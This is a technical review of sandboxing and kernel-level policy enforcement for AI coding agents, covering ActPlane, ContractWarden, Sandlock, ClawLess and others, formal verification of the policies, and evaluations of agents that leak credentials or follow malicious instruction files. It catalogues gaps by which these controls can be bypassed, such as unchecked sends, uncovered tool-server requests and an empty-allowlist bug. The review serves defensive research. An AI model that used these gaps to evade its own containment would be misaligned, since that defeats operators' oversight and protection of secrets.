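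Zheng and colleagues chose to track whole processes and files because tracking individual bytes through memory, though more precise, adds much more overhead. The coarser method works best for short-lived programs. A small program that reads `.env`, does one job and exits causes few problems for other programs, while a shell that stays open all day accumulates the labels of all the data it reads.

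### Telling the agent what happened

An LSM hook can return only an error number. This indicates that Linux refused the operation, but not which policy was responsible or what would satisfy it. An agent that receives "permission denied" after trying to commit could easily conclude that the folder's permissions are wrong and start changing them.

ActPlane adds the explanation outside the kernel. When a rule matches, the kernel sends the rule's number to a program that looks up the rule's name and reason. The program writes both to a feedback file, and the harness passes them from the file to the model.

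ContractWarden keeps its reports separate from its decisions. It puts reports in a buffer of limited size, and when the buffer is full, it drops reports and counts how many it dropped. Too many events can therefore leave a gap in the record, but they can't make ContractWarden allow an action it would otherwise refuse.

### Other ways to divide the work

ActPlane and ContractWarden make their decisions inside the Linux kernel. Other systems use the kernel mainly to confine the agent, and they make some decisions elsewhere, usually because those decisions need information or computation that doesn't fit in a kernel hook.

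ClawLess puts a user-space kernel, which is an ordinary program, between the agent and Linux. It handles most of the agent's system calls itself, so less of the Linux kernel is exposed to attack. Lu and colleagues count one published vulnerability in ten years for containers of this kind, compared with 37 for Docker, the standard container software. The comparison somewhat overstates the user-space kernel's advantage, because Docker has far more users and so probably gets more scrutiny. The separate sandbox for downloaded scripts also uses a user-space kernel.

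ClawLess applies its rules through an eBPF program attached to the point where system calls begin. The program reads each call's number and jumps to a separate handler for that call, which an operator can replace without stopping the system. However, the attachment point is a tracepoint, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how a failed check there stops the call. The user-space kernel could stop the call, but the refusal would have to arrive before the operation takes effect.

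Sandlock sorts policy rules by when the facts needed to apply them become available. If a rule can be decided before the program starts, such as which folders the program may read, Sandlock gives it to Landlock or seccomp. If a rule depends on facts known only at run time, such as the destination of a connection, the kernel pauses the system call while a separate supervisor program decides. None of this requires administrator rights, whereas loading eBPF programs at LSM hooks generally does.

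Another thread can change a value between the check and its use. This risk keeps seccomp filters from following pointers, and it also applies to a supervisor outside the kernel. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the destination address once, checks its copy, and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the program's socket. Before inspecting a new program's arguments, it freezes every thread and process that could change them. If it can't freeze them, it blocks the launch.

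The risk that a path could change after the check also limits which rules Sandlock can express. Sandlock lets the surrounding application watch events and tighten the policy, for instance by removing network access when a certain program starts. But Wang and Zheng leave file paths out of these events because of that risk, so the application can't use them to cut off the network when a program opens `.env`.

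Sandlock's solution is to split the task into stages with separate permissions. One stage can read `.env` but has no network access, and the next has network access but can't read `.env`. A pipe carries the first stage's output to the second. This avoids labels, which tend to spread, but Sandlock doesn't control what goes through the pipe. If the first stage prints the password, the second can send it, whereas ContractWarden would have passed the restriction on with the data.

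Strands Box, the AWS sandbox for Macs, moves most policy decisions out of the kernel. According to Help Net Security, macOS's Seatbelt confines the agent so that it can leave only through the sandbox's four checkpoints. The checkpoints work with commands and web requests, so they preserve more of a policy's meaning than a kernel hook does. For example, if a rule allows three Slack messages in ten minutes, the fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule.

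Strands Box can also make part of the `.env` rule unnecessary. For configured keys, the agent holds only a placeholder, and the network gateway inserts the real key as the request leaves. If the agent prints its environment variables, it reveals only placeholders for those keys.

This approach requires a larger trusted computing base. The shell interpreter, the Python interpreter and the network gateway all have to work correctly, and AWS's Marc Brooker concedes that bugs in this code "could mean bypassed policy". A small table of bits in the kernel can express fewer policies, but it has less code in which an attacker could find mistakes.

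In *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents*, a blog post about its own products, Tigera claims that administrators can use one language, Cedar, to write policies that apply at a network gateway and also compile to eBPF programs in the kernel. The gateway checks identity and delegation, such as whether one agent may act for another, while the kernel programs handle files and connections.

Tigera writes that only the part of a policy relevant to the kernel compiles and the rest stays at the gateway, although it also claims in the same post that "the policy you wrote is the policy that gets enforced everywhere". An administrator would need to know which part is which. Tigera's kernel example approves destinations by host name and files by path pattern, but Tigera doesn't explain how the compiler turns these into addresses and inodes. The post includes no measurements, so the claim about enforcement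 is best read as a description of a product's design.

Tigera's choice of error numbers could also cause problems. When an agent tries to access a forbidden file, the kernel may return the error for a file that doesn't exist. If the file is `.env`, the agent might create a new one, and a developer would then have to work out why the application had stopped accepting its passwords.

### When an empty rule allows everything

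A compiler also needs a rule for cases where part of a policy is missing or the machine can't enforce it. Sandlock needs Landlock features that arrived in Linux 6.12, and it refuses to run on older kernels. If it ran with only the available protections, it would enforce a weaker policy than the one the user wrote, possibly without the user knowing.

An empty list is harder to handle because it can be a deliberate choice. A user who leaves a policy's list of approved domains empty probably means that the agent may not use the network. But many programs treat an empty setting as one that the user hasn't filled in, and skip the check.

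Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a tool for restricting what programs can do with files and the network, had this fault. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, records that the tool didn't properly enforce its network sandbox when the policy listed no allowed domains. The blog post *allowedDomains* quotes the documentation as saying that an empty list meant no network access. For a domain d, the documented rule was

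allow d ⇔ d ∈ A

but the tool behaved as if the rule were

allow d ⇔ A is empty or d ∈ A

Anthropic corrected this in version 0.0.16. The two rules differ only for an empty list, which is the strictest network policy a user can write, so a test with an approved domain in the list couldn't have revealed the mistake. ContractWarden reads the rules back from the kernel before it opens the gate. This can confirm that the rules have arrived, but not that the software interprets them as their author meant. A simple additional precaution is to attempt one forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, and to cancel the task if the connection succeeds.

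## What verifiers prove and what they leave unproved

The fault in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime made it enforce the wrong rule without crashing or producing an error message. An eBPF program with the same fault would pass the kernel's own verifier. Calling a kernel rule "verified" therefore means little without specifying what has been proved about it. The proof could be of any of four statements, and proving one doesn't establish the next.

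| Statement | What can still be wrong if it holds |
|---|---|
| The kernel program is safe to run | The program may allow everything |
| The policy has a stated property | The kernel may enforce a different policy |
| The compiled code matches the formal policy | The policy may be a bad one |
| The formal policy matches the intent | Nobody can prove this statement |

### The program is safe to run

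The eBPF verifier runs when somebody loads a program into the kernel. It follows every path through the program without executing it and records the range of values that each register (one of the processor's storage slots) could hold along each path.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that this analysis is meant to establish. A program may access only memory that the kernel has made available to it, and it must treat the data there as the right type. It must release any lock it takes, terminate, and avoid dividing by zero or overflowing the kernel's small stack. It can call the rest of the kernel only through a limited set of helper functions, and the verifier checks those calls too.

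All of these properties concern programming errors that could crash or hang the kernel. None concerns what the program decides. This illustrative program runs whenever a process opens a connection:

```
SEC("lsm/socket_connect")
int BPF_PROG(env_rule, struct socket *sock,
             struct sockaddr *addr, int addrlen)
{
    return 0;
}
```

Although it is named `env_rule`, the program permits every connection because it always returns 0, which means "allow" at this hook. The verifier accepts the program because it takes no locks, calls no helper functions and finishes at once.

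ActPlane stores its rules in a table that the eBPF program reads as data, so the verifier's result depends even less on the policy. The verifier generally treats such data as unknown, and it would return the same result whether the table contained the `.env` rule, the opposite rule or no rule.

The verifier can also accept an unsafe program. *BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2021 flaw in which a program could check that a 64-bit number wasn't zero and then divide by its lower 32 bits, even if those bits were all zero. The verifier treated the check as sufficient and accepted the division by zero.

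BeePL, a language for writing eBPF programs, rules out such errors earlier. Its compiler replaces a risky division with a test that returns 0 if the divisor is zero. If a helper function might return no pointer, the program must handle that case before using the result. The body of a loop can't change how many times the loop runs. Priya and colleagues prove that a program that passes BeePL's type checks terminates, stays within the bounds of its data structures, and never reads uninitialised memory, follows a null pointer or produces an undefined result.

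These proofs are on paper, so their correctness depends on human readers. BeePL's translation to C is also proved on paper. To compile the C to eBPF bytecode, the researchers extended CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input does. They checked their extension with the proof assistant Rocq. The parser and the code that prints the result have no proof. The researchers say that BeePL only partly covers the safe use of helper functions and doesn't check stack use.

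The compiler proof could be useful for policy, because a correct check written in C would remain correct when compiled to bytecode. However, the proof would also hold for a program that only runs `return 0` and checks nothing.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Jia and colleagues examined 72 changes that developers had made to popular eBPF projects because of such rejections, and 27 of them split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. A program writes n bytes into the buffer and then at most 800 − n bytes after them, so the second write always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the range of each number separately, so it calculates that the second write could start as late as byte 800 and be as long as 800 bytes. It rejects the program because the write might reach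 byte 1,600.

A recent remedy lets somebody outside the kernel supply the missing argument. The verifier writes the formula

P ∧ ¬C

where P describes the path through the program (here, that n is between 0 and 800) and C is the safety condition (the write ends by byte 800). The formula describes an unsafe run. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for such a run. If there is none, it produces a proof, which in this case has 33 steps. The kernel only has to check the steps, which is much easier than finding them.

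The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising an existing checker. One of its rules simplified comparisons between products as if numbers could grow without limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the rule could establish a false equation, from which anything can be proved. The researchers built a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula, which would have let an unsafe program through.

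Keel is their replacement, with machine-checked proofs of three properties:

- It accepts a proof only if no values make the formula true.
- Its C code has no undefined behaviour and frees all the memory it allocates.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

Keel also checked proofs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. But it relies on the correctness of the C compiler, the researchers' models of C and of the kernel's functions, and the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula. If the verifier writes the wrong safety condition, Keel will correctly confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Even the right condition covers matters such as where a buffer ends, not who may read `.env`.

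### The policy has a stated property

The same method works for policies. The formula now describes a request that the policy allows and a requirement forbids. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the policy meets the requirement for every request the formula can describe.

Suppose a team lets its agent connect to any server on port 443, provided the process hasn't read `.env`. Someone later adds two exceptions, one for the model's provider at 203.0.113.10 and one for the company's package server at 10.0.0.5. Let s be true if the process has read `.env`, and let h and p be the address and port it wants to connect to. The policy allows a request when

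A = (p = 443 ∧ ¬s) ∨ h = 203.0.113.10 ∨ h = 10.0.0.5

The requirement is that a process which has read `.env` may contact only the model's provider, so it forbids a request when

F = s ∧ h ≠ 203.0.113.10

The solver looks for values that make A ∧ F true. F requires s to be true, which rules out the first part of A, and it excludes the provider's address, which rules out the second. The third part remains, so the solver might return s = true, h = 10.0.0.5 and p = 22. The team learns that a process with the passwords can send them to the package server. After they add ¬s to the package server exception, no part of A is compatible with F, and the solver reports that no such request exists. With ordinary 32-bit addresses, this result covers about 563 trillion combinations of s, h and p, which the solver doesn't have to try one by one.

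The proof assumes that the value of s is correct. If a process gets the password through a channel the kernel doesn't track, s is false and the policy lets the process connect.

*Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (Pahuja, Tang and Tsoutsman, 2023) applies the method to SELinux. An administrator adds requirements to the policy as extra formulas, and a contradiction indicates a mistake. The case study is a vulnerability in Android 11. One rule let the phone's built-in system apps write to a folder from which Android installed updates automatically, so an attacker who controlled such an app could install malicious software. The rule was hard to spot because Android's policy fills more than 200 files of 100 to 200 lines each. Adding the requirement that only the installer and the recovery mode may write to the folder produces a contradiction.

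The method is fast enough to use, since an artificial policy of about 12,000 statements took roughly five minutes to check. But the researchers did the case study after the vulnerability was public, when they already knew which requirement to write. To catch it earlier, someone would have had to think of writing a requirement for that folder.

Lu and colleagues describe ClawLess as enforcing "formally verified policies". They use a solver to verify that a configuration agrees with the rules of their model. For example, the solver reports a violation if a developer lets the agent run a script directly, because another rule sends all scripts to the sandbox.

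Two of their published rules show how useful such a check can be. To keep the agent away from the folder `/secure`, they give it an empty set of permissions there:

P(e, Agent) = ∅ for every e in `/secure`

One rule gives the agent an empty permission set for every file in `/secure`, and another gives it `NoExecute` on every entity. A set can't be empty and also contain `NoExecute`, so the rules conflict as soon as `/secure` contains a file. A solver would find this conflict immediately. Read literally, the first rule also lets the agent run the files in `/secure` as programs, because `NoExecute` takes away that ability and an empty set doesn't include it. The solver can't detect this problem unless a further requirement forbids running those files.

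Cedar's designers also modelled the policy language itself, as Cutler and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. They wrote the model in Lean, a proof assistant that Keel also uses, and proved that Cedar always refuses requests by default and that `forbid` always overrides `permit`. They also proved that a policy that passes Cedar's validator can't cause certain kinds of error when it runs. Their translation of policies into formulas is sound and complete, so the solver neither overlooks a counterexample nor reports a false one.

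The engine that applications use is a separate Rust program that has not been proved correct. The developers test it by giving the engine and the model large numbers of random policies and requests, then investigating any disagreement. This testing is unusually thorough, but it would miss a disagreement that no random input triggers.

Some properties are hard to state as a formula. A common requirement is that an agent have no more access than its task needs, but usually nobody can list those needs in advance. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, find out by experiment whether the permissions that an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` asks for are necessary. A language model first turns the file's requests into a list of permissions. The agent then does the task with all of them, and again with each one removed in turn. A permission p counts as unnecessary if

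Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ Access₋ₚ ⊊ Access

Y is the result with every permission, and Y₋ₚ is the result without p. Both must pass the task's tests. The last condition is met only if removing p reduced the agent's access. For instance, if the agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission to read one file in that folder does not reduce its access.

In the researchers' example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the instruction file requires the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The agent can still rename the function with the connection blocked, so Aletheia flags the file. In the evaluation, it flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones.

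These figures are hard to generalise because every test used the same model and the same renaming task. Renaming a function needs no credentials or outside server, so almost any request for them would look unnecessary. A harmless file that explains how to publish a release could fail for the same reason.

The results also provide little evidence about the smallest set of permissions the agent needs. If the agent fails without a permission, it may have made a bad plan. And if it has two editing tools, it can still work when either one is removed but may fail when both are.

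### The compiled code matches the policy

The best-known proof that a kernel enforces an access-control policy concerns seL4. This is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary processes. A process can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the process can't forge. The proofs connect four descriptions of the system:

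1. The access-control policy is a graph. Its nodes are groups of processes and memory, and its arrows say what each group may do to another.
2. The abstract specification defines what every kernel operation does. Sewell and colleagues proved in 2011 that these operations respect the policy.
3. The C code, about 8,700 lines in the original proof, does only what the specification permits. Klein and colleagues proved this in 2009.
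4. The machine code behaves as the C code does. Sewell, Myreen and Klein showed this in 2013 with a tool that compares the compiler's output with its input, so nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct.

The 2011 result is an integrity theorem. Let σ and σ′ be the states of the system before and after a step that the kernel takes for group l. In simplified form, for every object x,

σ(x) ≠ σ′(x) ⇒ the policy lets l change objects that belong to x's group

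A companion theorem shows that no group can acquire more authority than the policy gives it.

Murray and colleagues added an information-flow theorem in 2013. If the policy has no path from the group that holds `.env` to the group that uses the network, changing the password can't change anything the second group observes. This is the strict reading of the `.env` rule. A monitor can't enforce it by watching a single run, but a proof can establish it by covering all possible runs.

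Secrecy made the chain of proofs harder to build because each level may rule out behaviour that the level above allowed, and removing possible runs can expose a secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to revise the abstract specification so that it left open no choice whose outcome a process could observe.

The theorems apply only if the hardware works as the model describes, the start-up code and the short passages of assembly language are correct, devices don't write to memory without the kernel's control, and the system starts with capabilities that match the policy. The information-flow theorem also requires that the groups run on a fixed schedule and that interrupts from devices other than the timer are switched off, and it doesn't cover timing channels.

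The policy is also fixed, so it can't express a rule like "the agent may connect until it reads `.env`". A designer would have to put the secret and the network in separate groups, perhaps with a trusted filter between them. The theorem would then ensure that data could pass between the groups only through the filter, but not that the filter made good decisions.

Linux has no comparable chain, partly because of its size. It has tens of millions of lines of code, a new release about every two months, and no complete formal specification. Its drivers, file systems and network software run with full privileges, so a bug in any of them could overwrite the table where ActPlane or ContractWarden keeps its labels. A proof would therefore have to cover all of that code.

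The proof would also have to show that every way of reading or sending data passes through a check. ClawLess relies on a hand-made table of system calls for this, without a proof that the table is complete. Such a table can miss operations made through Linux's `io_uring` interface, which since 2019 has let programs queue reads and writes in shared memory without separate `read` or `write` calls.

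Even on Linux, individual steps of the translation can be proved correct. If someone wrote a policy check in C, the CompCert extension behind BeePL could compile it to eBPF bytecode with a machine-checked proof. That proof would not cover the kernel's translation of the bytecode into machine code, or whether the kernel runs the check at the right moments.

ActPlane's translation step has no such proof, and Zheng and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one. They leave the compiler and the runner, which loads the rules, outside the trusted computing base, reasoning that bugs there can weaken only the agent's own rules. This is right for rules that the agent adds during a task, because the checker in the kernel protects the inherited rules.

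The most important rules are in the policy loaded before the agent starts. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees for these rules, but the guarantees depend on the runner, which compiles and loads them. Suppose the compiler gives `.env` one label but makes the network rule check for another, which nothing ever receives. The rule would never apply, even though the kernel engine worked perfectly and the agent couldn't alter the table. The runner also attaches the `AGENT` label to the first process. If it failed to do so, no rule that begins with `if AGENT` would have any effect.

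It seems more accurate to count the compiler and runner as trusted. They total about 3,200 lines of code, against 1,800 for the kernel engine, so including them nearly triples the code that has to be correct. Defining the trusted policy as the compiled table instead of the text would rescue the claim, but somebody would then have to check the table itself, which is mostly numbers.

A better solution could be modeled on the seL4 tool that compares C with machine code. A small, separate checker could read each compiled table and use a solver to search for a sequence of events on which the table and the original rules disagree. ActPlane's limits of 64 labels and 128 rules make this plausible, although conditions on the order of events would complicate the comparison. The compiler could then stay outside the trusted computing base, because the checker would catch its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues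 don't report having such a checker.

### The policy matches the intent

A proof derives one formal statement from others, so it cannot start from an intention. Somebody first has to write the intention in a formal language, and whether they have done so correctly depends on what they meant. Proving that a second formal version is equivalent to the first doesn't settle this, since both may contain the same misunderstanding.

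Even very simple intentions can go wrong in this way. Pahuja and colleagues wanted to state that no two SELinux users share an identifier. The formula they printed amounts to

¬∃ u₁, u₂ : id(u₁) = id(u₂)

The formula doesn't require u₁ and u₂ to be different, and every user has the same identifier as itself, so the formula can never be true as written. A solver would find a contradiction in every policy, even a good one. The program used in the speed test was presumably different, because the test used a constraint that the solver could satisfy. Adding u₁ ≠ u₂ corrects the formula.

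To catch this kind of error, one can use the solver to check that the rules and background assumptions can all be true together before testing whether a policy can break a requirement. If they can't, that test will report that no forbidden request exists, whatever the policy allows.

Examples help catch errors that leave the formulas consistent. The policy's author decides what should happen to some sample requests, and a program compares those decisions with the rule's results. The requests have to include some that the author wants to allow, and the person who writes them should not have seen the formal rule. Reviewers need the same independence. Back-translation can help them but is poor at catching dropped conditions.

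Solvers can also find the examples most worth asking about. Given the "at some point" and "since the last edit" versions of the rule about tests, a solver can search for a short run on which they give different results, and would find "tests pass, edit, commit". The rule's author can easily say whether the agent should be able to make that commit, even if they have no opinion about temporal operators.

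The wording of the `.env` rule leaves at least five yes-or-no questions open, including whether it covers encoded copies and how it applies to the model's provider. Five such questions allow 32 possible readings. Five well-chosen examples would narrow these to one, and the rule's author might also notice questions they had never considered.

The solver can find only differences that the formal model can represent. If the model includes files and connections but not environment variables, the solver will never produce the case in which the agent inherits passwords from the shell. To find that case, someone has to know how developers store their passwords, or try to get a password out of a real machine.

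## How well translated policies work in tests

A translated rule can be wrong even if every proof about it holds. Checking for this requires running an agent under the rule and counting the violations it lets through and the harmless actions it blocks. Zheng and colleagues did this for ActPlane with three sets of tasks. Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden with small programs that attempt particular operations. These tests show more exactly what the kernel refuses, but they don't involve an agent.

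### ActPlane's compliance experiment

Zheng and colleagues selected 38 of the 607 rules in their study of software projects, two or three from each of 15 projects. Twenty of these rules concern a single event, and the other 18 depend on earlier events, as the rule about tests does.

For each rule, a language model wrote five traces, which are realistic sequences of prompts, file edits and commands. Two comply with the rule but come close to breaking it or appear to break it. The other three break it. In one, the agent performs the forbidden operation directly through a tool call, and in the other two, the effect happens inside a program that the agent starts. In total, there are 76 compliant traces and 114 violating ones. The model had no information about the systems under test.

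A different model translated the rules into formal policies without seeing the traces. The researchers then replayed each trace and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. They compared five systems:

- a language model that allows or blocks each tool call
- fixed text patterns that search each tool call for forbidden commands
- FIDES, which tracks the flow of information between tool calls
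- ActPlane's kernel engine without explanations
- ActPlane with explanations.

Another language model judged the results. The system was correct on a violating trace if it intervened and made the agent aware of the violation, and correct on a compliant trace if it did not intervene.

| System | Violations handled correctly | Missed violations | Compliant traces left alone | False blocks | Correct overall |
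|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 70 | 48 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 76 | 48 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 73 | 52 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane, no explanations | 27 | 87 | 75 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 28 | 58 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane leads mainly because it catches violations that occur inside programs the agent starts. The five systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the three that check tool calls caught almost none of the violations in one of the two indirect groups.

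A system that never intervened would score 40 per cent overall, by getting all 76 compliant traces right. One that objected to every trace with a clear message would score 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of the traces are violations. The three tool-call systems score between these two baselines. The language-model filter intervened wrongly in 37 per cent of the compliant traces and correctly in 39 per cent of the violating ones, so it hardly distinguished between them on this test.

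ActPlane does distinguish violations from compliant traces, but it still stopped or warned against 18 of the 76 compliant ones (24 per cent). If only one in 20 of an agent's traces were violations, these test rates would imply about 38 correct interventions and 225 false ones per 1,000 traces. Ordinary work should produce fewer false interventions, because the researchers designed the compliant traces to be difficult.

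The judge is another source of doubt, because in the main experiment the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, served as the tested agent, the language-model filter and the judge. The researchers reviewed the judgements that the model had flagged for checking and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. Frequent errors are therefore unlikely, but there could still be rare ones. With a second model in all three roles, ActPlane scored 77.4 per cent and again came first. This suggests that the result isn't specific to one model, though both experiments used the same rules and traces.

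### Most of the errors came from translation

Of ActPlane's 18 false blocks, 17 happened because the translated rule was too broad. Most of its 28 missed violations also seem to come from the rules. The researchers showed the translating model what had happened in the missed traces and let it revise each rule once, and ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28 correctly on a rerun. If these results are taken at face value, the kernel engine could have avoided 43 of the 46 errors with better-worded rules.

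The revision is weaker evidence of how well ActPlane would do in practice, because the model revised each rule using the same trace that then tested it. The researchers reran only the missed violations, so they could not tell whether the revised rules also stopped more harmless actions. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent. They report that detection rose to 94.7 per cent, which is 108 of the 114 violations, but adding 26 new successes to the original 86 gives 112.

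A team can use the same method if the first violation would do little harm, as with a commit without tests, because it can correct the rule afterward. Correcting the rule can't undo a leak of the passwords in `.env`, so the team needs to use a planted password to find the fault in that rule before any real password is at risk.

### What an explanation adds

When a rule matches, full ActPlane passes the reason for the rule to the agent, which can then run the missing tests and try to commit again. Without these explanations, the engine detected 86 of the 114 violations (75.4 per cent), but the judge counted only 27 of those (31.4 per cent) as ending in compliance. With explanations, the engine detected 88 violations, and the judge counted 86 of those (97.7 per cent) as ending in compliance.

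False blocks also rose, from 1 to 18, although explaining a rule doesn't make it match more actions. The increase probably comes from the scoring. The judge is instructed to count any report, warning or corrective message on a compliant trace as a false block, even if the operation went ahead. When a `notify` rule matches a harmless action, full ActPlane therefore gets a false block because the agent receives the warning. Without explanations, the agent presumably receives no message, so the judge counts nothing. If the engine had refused those 18 operations, the judge should have counted the refusals in both versions.

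The same point affects the 31.4 per cent figure. If many of the detected violations matched `notify` rules, the version without explanations let them proceed without warning the agent, so it had no reason to change course. The comparison then combines the effect of explaining a refusal with the effect of giving any warning at all, and probably overstates the effect of explaining a refusal. About two thirds of the clauses written for the full set of 607 policies used `notify`, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the proportion for these 38 rules.

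The 97.7 per cent is also a generous measure of compliance. A violation counts as handled correctly if the agent learns of it and may try to comply, whether or not it finishes the task. For a `notify` rule, a visible report is enough, even though the forbidden operation has already happened. That standard suits advice about running tests, but it would also count a warning issued after a password has left the machine as a success.

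*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, made at the level of tool calls, in which the system refused the forbidden call in every condition. The researchers reran 70 attack cases in which their policy refused something, changing only what the agent was told. Among the cases with a refusal, the agent went on to complete the user's task in 50 per cent when it received a structured explanation and in 32.5 per cent when it received the generic message "Tool call denied". No attack succeeded in either condition. Explanations therefore seem to help considerably, but much less than the ActPlane figures suggest. The two studies also measure different things, since finishing a task is harder than acknowledging a rule.

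Unexplained limits can also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with limited network access, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. The agents learned of these limits only through ordinary error messages. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and few came from agents that stopped early.

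Explanations couldn't recover all of that loss, because seven of the tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show how much of the rest they would recover.

### Unsafe requests in an office

ActPlane's second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials, wiping a system's settings or altering financial records. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote a policy based only on the task's description. The agent couldn't weaken that policy.

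Without ActPlane, the agent produced an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74 per cent) before the harm was complete. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks in which the unprotected agent had behaved safely, because a rule matched a harmless operation close to the forbidden one.

The 74 per cent applies to requests that are themselves unsafe, which gives the policy writer a strong hint about what to forbid. When an attack arrives later, in a web page or an email, the task description contains no such hint. The 16 per cent is also hard to apply elsewhere. Every task in the benchmark involves something unsafe, so the test doesn't measure how often ActPlane would interrupt ordinary office work. Zheng and colleagues also say they exclude the 58 tasks without a usable policy from the prevention rate, so an unsafe outcome in one of them wouldn't count as a miss.

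They sort the 28 misses into three kinds, without saying how many belong to each:

- The harm was in a message. The kernel can detect that the agent sent something over a permitted connection, but not that the text was abusive or deceptive.
- The harm was in the contents of a file that the agent was allowed to write.
- The harm happened inside another service, for example through an upload to a file server or a change to a database. The policy contained a matching rule, but ActPlane had no hook where the effect took place.

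Additional hooks that interpret the services' protocols could reduce the third kind. The first two require a check that can judge content, usually one closer to the agent. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, support combining the two levels. They collected 4,047 agent sessions, each with a record of the agent's messages and a record of its system calls, and tested four types of attack detector on them. System calls alone helped identify attacks, but the two records together generally worked better than either one. The detectors classify sessions and don't refuse operations, so the study doesn't measure how much harm a combined system would prevent.

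### A small coding test

In the third test, Zheng and colleagues measured whether ActPlane helps an agent on complete coding tasks. They used the 21 tasks, out of 217 in the OctoBench benchmark, that had at least one requirement ActPlane could enforce. A language model scored the results against the benchmark's checklists. Compared with no enforcement, the score for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points and the score for implementation and testing rose by 9.7. The score for compliance, which one would expect to improve most, rose by only 2.8.

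With 21 tasks, much of a difference this size could be due to chance. A second agent also helped the first by writing and refining the rules during the work, so some of the improvement may have come from its advice and not from enforcement.

### ContractWarden's 19 properties

Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties of ContractWarden, running each test 30 times in random order. All 570 runs passed. The team judged each run by whether the kernel returned the right error and whether any forbidden effect remained on the machine, not by the system's own log.

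Several tests cover weak points of the `.env` rule. In one, a process opens a connection, sends data successfully, reads a protected file and tries to send again. The second attempt must fail. In another, a task writes to a file after acquiring the restriction, and a second task that reads the file must lose network access. Others check that the restriction follows data through pipes and local sockets, that it doesn't spread from a child process to its parent merely because the child exits, and that a task never starts if its setup fails.

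Repeating the 19 tests 30 times helps find timing faults, which may appear in only some runs, but the 570 runs still cover only 19 different tests. One of these confirms a limit rather than a protection. It passes if ContractWarden protects a file 31 folders deep but not one 32 deep. The tests show that the kernel carries out a given contract on the paths tested, but not how an agent would respond to it, because no language model took part.

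Cui and colleagues then tried the same 19 properties on a fixed version of ActPlane, once each. ActPlane passed 9, partly met 4, failed 3 and didn't support 2. On the last, its behaviour was too different to compare. It fell short mainly because it had no check when a process sends data, could leave an empty file behind after refusing to let a process create one, and didn't pass labels through some local sockets.

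ContractWarden's designers chose the properties from the threats they had built it to withstand, so its score of 19 against 9 doesn't show that it is the better system. A list based on ActPlane's 18 cross-event rules would probably reverse the ranking, because ContractWarden can't express a condition such as "the tests have passed since the last edit". Cui and colleagues say that the properties suit their system better and don't cover ActPlane's rules about the order of events.

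The individual results are more informative than the totals. The missing check on sending matters a great deal to a team that wants to enforce the `.env` rule, even though ActPlane passed nine properties, but it is irrelevant to a team that only wants to enforce the rule about tests.

### No independent replication

Nobody outside the ActPlane team appears to have repeated its compliance, safety or coding experiments, and ContractWarden's results also come only from its designers. Apart from Cui and colleagues' comparison, the closest thing to an outside check on ActPlane is *guardscope*, in which Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) ran 15 fixed actions on a machine protected by ActPlane and used a separate kernel sensor to check which ones ActPlane had examined.

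ActPlane examined and allowed six actions, stopped one, and didn't examine the other eight. Seven of those eight were requests from the harness to its tool servers, which ActPlane's hooks don't cover. The eighth was a message sent over UDP, the protocol that ordinary name lookups use. Cui and colleagues had also found that ActPlane runs no check when a process sends data, so two outside groups now have evidence of this gap.

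Toyoda and colleagues also found that ActPlane loaded on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others. Cui and colleagues had needed a particular version too. For now, a team that updates its kernel can't assume that its policy will still load.

This test doesn't replicate the compliance experiment, because no language model chose the actions and the test didn't measure whether the rules were right. ActPlane may have checked and allowed actions that a good policy would forbid. As Toyoda and colleagues point out, one successful refusal is little evidence of how well a system enforces its policies.

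### The cost in speed

The published figures for ActPlane's effect on speed range from 1.9 to 179 per cent, depending on what the computer was doing.

| Workload | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an agent's tool actions, 32 rules | 1.9% | Not tested |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% | Not tested |
| Repeated file access, virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
| Repeated file access, physical machine | 137–179% | 36–62% |

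The first two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who report that the slowdown stayed below 8.4 per cent even with 100 rules. The last two come from Cui and colleagues.

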